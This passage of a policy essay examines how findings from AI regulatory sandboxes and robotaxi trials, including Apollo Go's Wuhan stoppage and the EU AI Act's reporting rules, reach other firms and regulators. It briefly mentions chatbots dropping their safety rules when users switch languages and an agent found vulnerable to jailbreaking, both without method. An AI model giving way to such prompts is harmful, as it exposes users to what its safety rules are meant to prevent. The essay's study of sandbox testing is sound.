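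The disruption Waymo's cars caused during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025 depended much more on the size of the fleet. The cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to have cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Since July 2026, California has required companies to answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds. San Francisco's agencies had warned about stopped cars nearly three years before the blackout, when a small fleet caused the same problem on a smaller scale.

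### How Chinese cities admitted robotaxis

Chinese companies usually start in a closed test area and then apply to a city for a permit to test on particular public roads. National rules from 2021 allow a company to start carrying passengers after at least 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres (only about 620 miles) of road tests in the area, provided its cars have broken no traffic laws and caused no accidents. Cities then decide when the person in the driver's seat can move to the passenger seat and finally leave the car, and when the company can charge fares.

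The central government added a national pilot for cars with advanced self-driving systems in November 2023. Carmakers applied jointly with the companies that would operate the cars and the cities that would host them, and four ministries and agencies approved nine groups in June 2024. These pilots resemble the experimentation points in other fields, but most of the large robotaxi services grew out of city permits.

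The first cities to take part had industrial reasons to do so. In 2019 Wuhan set up a national test zone for connected cars in the district where Dongfeng, one of China's large state carmakers, has its headquarters. In August 2022 Wuhan and Chongqing became the first Chinese cities to let Baidu's Apollo Go charge for rides in cars with nobody at the wheel. Beijing began in Yizhuang, a planned industrial suburb with wide roads, where the authorities installed sensors at junctions. Local officials had similar career reasons to want success as officials who hosted other experiments. But Wuhan was a demanding choice, with heavy traffic, long bridges and many elevated roads.

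The services grew quickly. Apollo Go had more than 400 cars in Wuhan by mid-2024. By the second quarter of 2026, it operated in 28 cities worldwide and had driven over 240 million kilometres (about 150 million miles) with nobody at the wheel, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). That distance is similar to Waymo's, but outsiders cannot compare the two safety records because China, unlike the United States, does not publish a national file of individual robotaxi crashes.

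The public learns about robotaxi failures in China mainly from videos, news reports and short police notices. In August 2025, an Apollo Go car carrying a passenger fell into a construction pit in Chongqing. That December, Chinese media reported that a robotaxi run by the company Hello had hit two pedestrians in Zhuzhou and trapped one underneath. The Cruise crash had shown the industry two years earlier why a car needs to detect a person under it.

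### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go's cars stopped in Wuhan, some of them on major ring roads. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) reports that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's servers and stopped where they were, which their software treated as the lowest-risk response. Other drivers rear-ended some of them. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours, and the emergency buttons in the cars did not bring effective help.

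The police quickly published a short notice, and on 2 April a city transport official promised that the authorities would publish the results of their investigation. FintecDaily wrote in September that Baidu had still not disclosed the exact cause or what it had repaired. Other companies could learn that a fleet might stop all at once, but not which fault had stopped Baidu's fleet.

Apollo Go suspended its whole Wuhan service the day after the stoppage, which also led China to freeze new robotaxi authorisations across the country. China lifted the freeze in July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026). *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) reports that the developer Momenta then received a test licence in Shenzhen.

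Apollo Go resumed in Wuhan in August, but only in suburban districts with lighter traffic. Starting small again is sensible because it limits the damage if the cars stop a second time. But it will not show whether they can now clear a crowded elevated road, where the first stoppage was most dangerous.

National rules changed too. A draft standard completed in June requires a self-driving system to control the car by itself if communication becomes unstable or remote help fails. On 4 August, China announced its first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles (Zhang, 2026, *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*). Wuhan's experience therefore led to a much broader response than most trials produce, but Apollo Go's service there had long since grown beyond a small trial.

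### Which failures needed a large fleet?

| Failure | When it became public | Could an earlier stage have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|
| A rounding error shuts down a Pony.ai car | 2021, during driverless testing | It did, with three cars affected |
| Cars stop in traffic and obstruct firefighters | By January 2023, with small fleets | It did, but the state approved expansion |
| A Cruise car drags a pedestrian | October 2023 | Probably, with a dummy on a closed track |
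| Waymo cars pass stopped school buses | 2025, after expansion to new cities | Probably, with staged encounters and cameras |
| Waymo cars enter closed ramps | 2026, after freeway rides began | Yes, in a separate freeway trial |
| A blackout overwhelms Waymo's remote staff | December 2025 | Only in part, since the queue came from the number of cars |
| Apollo Go's fleet stops in Wuhan | March 2026 | The stopping in traffic, but not the citywide effect |

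A regulator could have listed the situations involving school buses, ramps and a trapped pedestrian without predicting anything new about AI, because traffic laws and decades of accident reports describe all three. Overlooking them is therefore harder to excuse than overlooking the blackout. Developers run many tests, but no regulator could have required one for every situation that later caused trouble, and the right test is easier to identify after a crash.

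The Wuhan failure was also partly foreseeable. Engineers could have cut the connection to a single car and seen that it stopped in a traffic lane. Since all the cars relied on the same servers, the engineers would then have needed only to ask what would happen if every car stopped at once. A one-car test could not have reproduced the blocked ring roads or the surge in calls to customer service, but it would have given Baidu and the city a reason to plan for them.

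## Do the lessons reach those who can act on them?

By September, Baidu had not disclosed what stopped its robotaxis in Wuhan, so other companies could not check their own cars for the same fault. A trial can likewise lead one firm to fix its product without preventing others from making the same mistake.

In the invented example, a nurse found that a telephone line treated chest pain as minor when callers described it as indigestion. Suppose that finding could help nine other health services that use similar software. The supplier may insist on keeping it confidential. The regulator may publish it as "issues with symptom classification", which is too vague for another nurse to know what to listen for. The medical regulator may not pass the report to the agency that sets the rules for telephone services. An official who could change those rules may read the report but have no duty to respond.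 If a finding has a 70% chance of getting past each of these four obstacles, fewer than a quarter of findings get past them all (0.7⁴ = 0.24).

Lessons from real trials have been lost in several of these ways. British fintech firms report to the FCA in confidence. Only general problems from Hong Kong's sandbox for banks were published. Canadian regulators had no deadline for turning what they learned from crypto platforms into general rules.

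### The EU's reporting chain

The AI Act sets out an unusually detailed route from a sandbox to the people who write the rules. *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* provides for three kinds of document:

| Document | Who sees it | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Exit report on one firm's project | The firm and the authority. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, need the firm's agreement. The public needs the agreement of both firm and authority. | Bodies that assess the product take the report "positively into account" |
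| Notice that an authority has suspended a test or a firm's participation | The AI Office | Article 57 specifies nothing |
| Annual report on the whole sandbox, including incidents and lessons | The AI Office and the AI Board. The public sees the report or an abstract. | The Commission takes it into account "where appropriate" |

The most detailed document is therefore the hardest to obtain. Even the Commission cannot read an exit report if the firm objects.

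Publishing reports only with firms' consent also skews what outsiders learn. Suppose 20 firms leave a sandbox and five of them found a serious fault. If 12 of the other 15 agree to publish but only one of the five does, 8% of the published reports (one in 13) will describe a serious fault, although 25% of the firms found one.

Annual reports avoid this problem because they do not depend on the firms' agreement. But an authority that supervised 20 projects may give each only a paragraph, and the public may see only an abstract. An entry such as "One participant corrected a safety issue" would be enough for a busy official but too vague to help anyone else.

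The Commission adopted common rules for the sandboxes on 10 November 2026, according to Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a Norwegian summary that reproduces their preamble. The preamble calls for a "wide dissemination of the outcomes" and also tells authorities to respect confidentiality. It encourages authorities to publish in a language that many firms in other countries can read. A Finnish company, for example, is unlikely to learn of a fault described only in Portuguese.

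An earlier draft, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), was more detailed. It required authorities to write an exit report within two months and list any serious incidents. If the firm refused publication, the authority could apparently still publish key findings that were not confidential. The draft treated information as open unless the firm had marked it confidential in its sandbox plan. This default favours openness because firms write the plan before testing, when they do not yet know what will go wrong, but a careful lawyer could get around it by marking all test results confidential in advance.

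The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2026) found parts of the draft unclear. It asked whether a firm must refuse to release the full report before authorities can publish key findings. It also wanted the rules to state explicitly that authorities must tell the AI Office about temporary suspensions as well as permanent ones. Temporary suspensions may be more useful as warnings, because they often mean someone found a danger and then a way to reduce it.

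The Commission can act on lessons that reach it by issuing guidance, revising the sandbox rules, or adding uses of AI to the list that the Act treats as high-risk. Changing the Act's main obligations takes a vote of the European Parliament and the member states. Article 57 doesn't oblige the Commission to answer an authority that reports a danger, or to explain why it did nothing.

The recommendation on sandboxes in all fields, which member states agreed on 4 December, has the same gap. It encourages authorities to exchange experiences, protect confidential information and work on joint guidance for evaluating sandboxes, according to The Brussels Times, but it is not binding.

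### Who puts the findings together?

One firm's discovery rarely justifies a new European rule, since the fault may be peculiar to its product. Someone has to collect similar cases and decide whether they form a pattern. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) assigns this work to national authorities, the AI Board, the AI Office and standards bodies, which sit between the firms and the Commission. These organisations can combine evidence only if it arrives in comparable form, and the tools for producing it that way are underdeveloped. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues favour software that records the requirements and tests for each product in a standard, machine-readable format. Some of them helped to design such a tool, so they have an interest in the idea, but comparable records are still needed.

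In an invented example, a Portuguese sandbox tests a legal assistant, and a Finnish one tests a tutoring program. Both products run on the same language model, and both stop following their safety rules when a user switches languages mid-sentence. Each authority sees the fault in only one product. Anyone who read both reports would suspect the model and could warn hundreds of other firms that use it. The EDPS similarly says that a sandbox organised around a single industry may reveal only the surface of a risk that has a common technical cause.

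The AI Office is the obvious reader for both exit reports because it supervises general-purpose models across the EU. But it receives them only if both firms agree.

*MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) traces what happened to findings from two real tests. In one, the researchers and Banque Internationale à Luxembourg looked for bias in Berry, the bank's customer service chatbot. The bank's staff wrote more than a hundred challenges in English, French and German, covering 11 categories such as country of origin. Thousands of runs produced no overt discrimination, but Berry's safety filters sometimes refused a legitimate request that mentioned one community and accepted a nearly identical one that mentioned another.

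The bank decided to adjust the chatbot in response to the finding. But the AI Act requires formal reporting mainly for serious incidents, and unfairly refusing to answer a question about a credit card does not count as one. Other banks with similar filters would learn of the problem only because the researchers published it.

The other test involved Covenance, an Italian start-up whose AI agent helps companies assess risks to personal data. Covenance took part in an EU-funded sandbox pilot in which legal experts played the national authority. The agent was vulnerable to jailbreaking (prompts designed to get round its safety rules), and it performed noticeably differently in English, Italian and French. Covenance added safeguards and promised to test the agent in every language it would use.

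The experts also noticed that Covenance had to pay for all the computing, which limited the testing. They planned to refer this finding to the AI Office, but Buscemi and colleagues write that without a clear route to Brussels it would remain "an anecdote in a single exit report". The finding is useful because small firms that cannot afford long tests will miss rare failures, but it concerns how to run a sandbox. The safety lesson was the jailbreaking problem, which led to changes at Covenance and a reporting format that others could reuse.

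In both cases, the lesson reached the firm that could repair the product. It is still untested whether lessons will pass from national authorities into European rules, and Buscemi and colleagues could illustrate that step only with a hypothetical account. Most national sandboxes do not exist yet, and the main obligations for high-risk systems start in December 2027 and August 2028. A firm can change its tests within weeks, but a European standard takes years, and the product may have changed completely by then.

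Sharing lessons within a country can start sooner. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, promised in *Trilateral pilot project for AI regulatory sandbox simulation successfully concluded* (2026) to pass its findings to state authorities and public institutions. Those findings were mainly about choosing participants and coordinating agencies. Other sandbox organisers can use them, but they will not make a particular product safer.

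### Trials that led to new rules

South Korea treats changing the law as a normal outcome of its sandboxes, which cover fields such as finance, information technology and manufacturing. The government approved 632 projects from 2019 through 2021 and reported that it had changed the relevant rules for about a fifth of them. The final share should be higher because many tests were still running.

These lessons were mostly about removing barriers. Korean law, for instance, used to forbid food businesses from sharing a kitchen, partly because germs could pass between them. The government let some businesses try it from 2019. Parliament then legalised shared kitchens and required operators to appoint a hygiene manager and carry insurance. The trial addressed a safety question, but it influenced the law mainly by showing that the ban could be lifted. The absence of outbreaks in a few kitchens is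 also weak evidence about the risk of rare ones.

Korea later required ministries to begin revising a rule once a test has shown that the product is safe. The EU has no such duty to respond. In Korea, a trial that reveals a danger can end a firm's exemption, but it does not trigger a similar process for warning other firms or tightening the rules for similar products already on sale.

Utah's law on mental-health chatbots, which took effect in May 2025, is more clearly about safety. It makes companies tell users that they are talking to an AI, restricts advertising in the conversation, and largely bans selling what users reveal about themselves. It also removes a barrier for companies by giving them a legal defence if they write and follow a safety policy.

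The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had made mental health its first subject of study. It signed an agreement with ElizaChat, a start-up developing a chatbot for teenagers, and consulted therapists and researchers. The law passed only months later, probably too soon for a live test to have contributed much. The safety lesson the office passed on therefore came mainly from expert advice, as did the changes to Doctronic's drug list. The office could share the lesson quickly because its founding statute requires it to report findings and recommend laws to legislators every year.

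In Britain, the AI Airlock is also closely linked to the people advising on new rules. In September 2025 the MHRA, which runs the Airlock, set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to give this advice, and it has said that the Airlock's findings feed into the commission's work. Some of these findings are mainly about barriers for manufacturers, such as whether each update needs a new assessment. Others are about safety, such as who must act when staff rely too much on an AI. A commission can settle such questions for the whole country, which a workshop about one product cannot. But the Airlock is only one of the commission's sources, so it will be hard to tell which recommendations it changed.

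### Trials whose lessons did not travel

British government departments test AI much more often than they share the results. When the National Audit Office surveyed 87 public bodies in 2023, 37% were already using AI and 70% were piloting or planning it. In March 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found no systematic way of gathering lessons from the pilots, and few examples of successful large-scale use. It told the technology department to start collecting and sharing evaluations.

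Lessons from failed pilots are especially easy to lose. The Guardian reported in January 2025 that the government had dropped at least six AI prototypes for the welfare system, including tools meant to help job centre staff and speed up disability payments. The details came partly from a freedom of information request. The prototypes may have failed for ordinary reasons, such as cost or unreliability, and nothing suggests they hurt anyone. But another department considering a similar tool would want to know whether the problem was cost or wrong answers to disabled claimants.

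This sharing should be easier than the EU's task. The departments have one employer and don't compete with each other, so confidentiality explains little of their failure to share. They more likely fail because writing up a disappointing pilot takes time, embarrasses the people who ran it and mostly benefits someone else.

Regulators have also struggled to run trials across borders. The Global Financial Innovation Network, a group of financial regulators led by the FCA, invited firms to test a product in several countries at once. In its 2020–21 round, 38 applications led to two live tests. Each firm had to satisfy every regulator it chose, and the regulators had different entry rules, legal powers and timetables. If three regulators each independently accepted half of all applicants, one applicant in eight would satisfy all three.

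In this round, the regulators mainly learned how hard it is to coordinate their procedures. They could learn little from two tests about whether a product that is safe in one country will harm customers in another. That is a loss, because a cross-border test is a good way to study external validity, meaning how far a result in one place holds elsewhere. The product and the firm stay the same while the customers differ, so any difference in the results is easier to interpret.

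### Do failures spread as fast as successes in China?

China spreads successes much more easily, because a ministry can order every province to follow a model it likes. By 2023 the central government had extended about 300 measures from its free trade zones to other parts of the country. It publishes lists of these measures in batches, so a mayor in another province can look up what worked and copy it.

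There is no equivalent list of the experiments that quietly stopped expanding, and a local leader hoping for promotion gains little by explaining why one stopped. Chinese officials have internal channels for bad news, including confidential bulletins that state journalists write for senior leaders. Beijing can learn of a failure this way while the next city, or a company about to make the same mistake, does not.

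News of a public failure spreads quickly. After the Wuhan stoppage, China froze robotaxi authorisations nationwide faster than the EU could have done under its sandbox rules. But an engineer in Shenzhen cannot learn what to fix from an order to stop. China's system seems to be good at reporting failures to the central government and sending back orders, but poor at spreading explanations of what went wrong.

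### Would publication keep firms away?

The argument for publishing failures is that many other firms can learn from one firm's mistake and protect their own customers. But sandboxes are voluntary, so a firm that expects its faults to appear in a public report can stay out, and then nobody learns from them.

Suppose a confidential sandbox would find 12 serious faults, each in a different firm's product. If compulsory publication deters a quarter of those firms from taking part, the sandbox finds only nine. Publication makes up for the loss if those nine reports help at least three other firms fix the same problems. In general, if publication reduces the number of faults found by a share *s*, each published fault has to help at least *s*/(1 − *s*) other firms on average to make up for the loss.

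If the firms with the most to hide avoid the sandbox, and they account for two-thirds of the faults, only four faults are left, and the lesson from each has to help two other firms. That may still be achievable when hundreds of companies use the same language model, but it is unlikely for an unusual medical device.

The evidence that publication deters firms is mostly opinion. The CybeRights Center's *Sandboxing Governance Models for Trustworthy AI and Data Use* (2026), a policy note, collects the views of lawyers, officials and researchers, many of whom met at a workshop in Brussels in May. Several warned that firms may decline to take part in sandboxes because the time, money and exposure required outweigh the benefits. They also acknowledged that little solid research exists on what participants gain, so it is hard to say how much exposure firms would tolerate.

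Some schemes have attracted many applicants while being open about their trials. Utah has been open about Doctronic's trial and still had dozens of further health care proposals to assess. The AI Airlock published the weaknesses of named products, and its second phase drew more applications than its pilot. But Phase 2 began six months before the pilot report came out, so the increase is weak evidence that publication doesn't deter firms. Applications for Phase 3 will be a better test. Neither scheme shows which firms decided not to apply.

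Firms accept far more public disclosure when they cannot sell a product without a trial. California publishes robotaxi companies' crash reports under their names, and the companies keep applying because they cannot operate there without a permit. American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results within a year, with extra time if the product is not yet on the market. But when DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked more than 4,000 of these trials in 2020, only 41% had reported on time, and 64% had reported at all. So a duty to publish has to be enforced, even when firms must run the trial.

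### Ways to share a failure

Most contributors to the CybeRights Center's note favour publishing in layers. The regulator would keep the technical file, and the public would get a substantive summary, including the risks the test revealed and how the firm reduced them. They consider failures especially valuable, because reporting only successes would defeat the purpose of a sandbox. Some also suggest anonymised case studies and a European collection of sandbox results, which the AI Board would search for common themes.

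Removing names works well in aviation, where NASA publishes pilots' reports of near misses without identifying the pilots. The United States has so many flights that readers can seldom guess who was involved. Sandboxes have far fewer participants. Phase 2 of the Airlock had seven products, and only one drafted notes from consultations, so people in the industry would have recognised TORTUS even if its name had been removed. A collection of reports from sandboxes across all 27 EU member states would make anonymity more realistic.

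A sandbox authority could also delay publishing what it finds, just as security researchers often give a software company 90 days to repair a flaw before they describe it in public. This would spare the firm some embarrassment and avoid showing attackers how to exploit an unrepaired product, but customers of other firms would remain exposed in the meantime. If a fault could kill someone, the authority would have to warn other regulators and affected firms at once, though it could publish its report later.

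Firms may also worry about what regulators will do with the information. According to the note, difficulty in meeting a requirement is not a sufficient reason to weaken it, and more often calls for clearer guidance. But a firm could conclude that admitting a failure will bring stricter rules for its whole industry. Regulators can reduce this fear by promising not to punish faults that a firm reports and repairs, though they can hardly promise never to change the rules.

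An authority could often publish the test instead of the result. The Commission's draft already required authorities to release benchmarks and testing tools developed in a sandbox if they had proved relevant to complying with the AI Act and did not infringe anyone's intellectual property. For the symptom line, the authority would release artificial calls in which people describe a heart attack as indigestion. Every other supplier could quickly run them through its own software without knowing whose product had failed.
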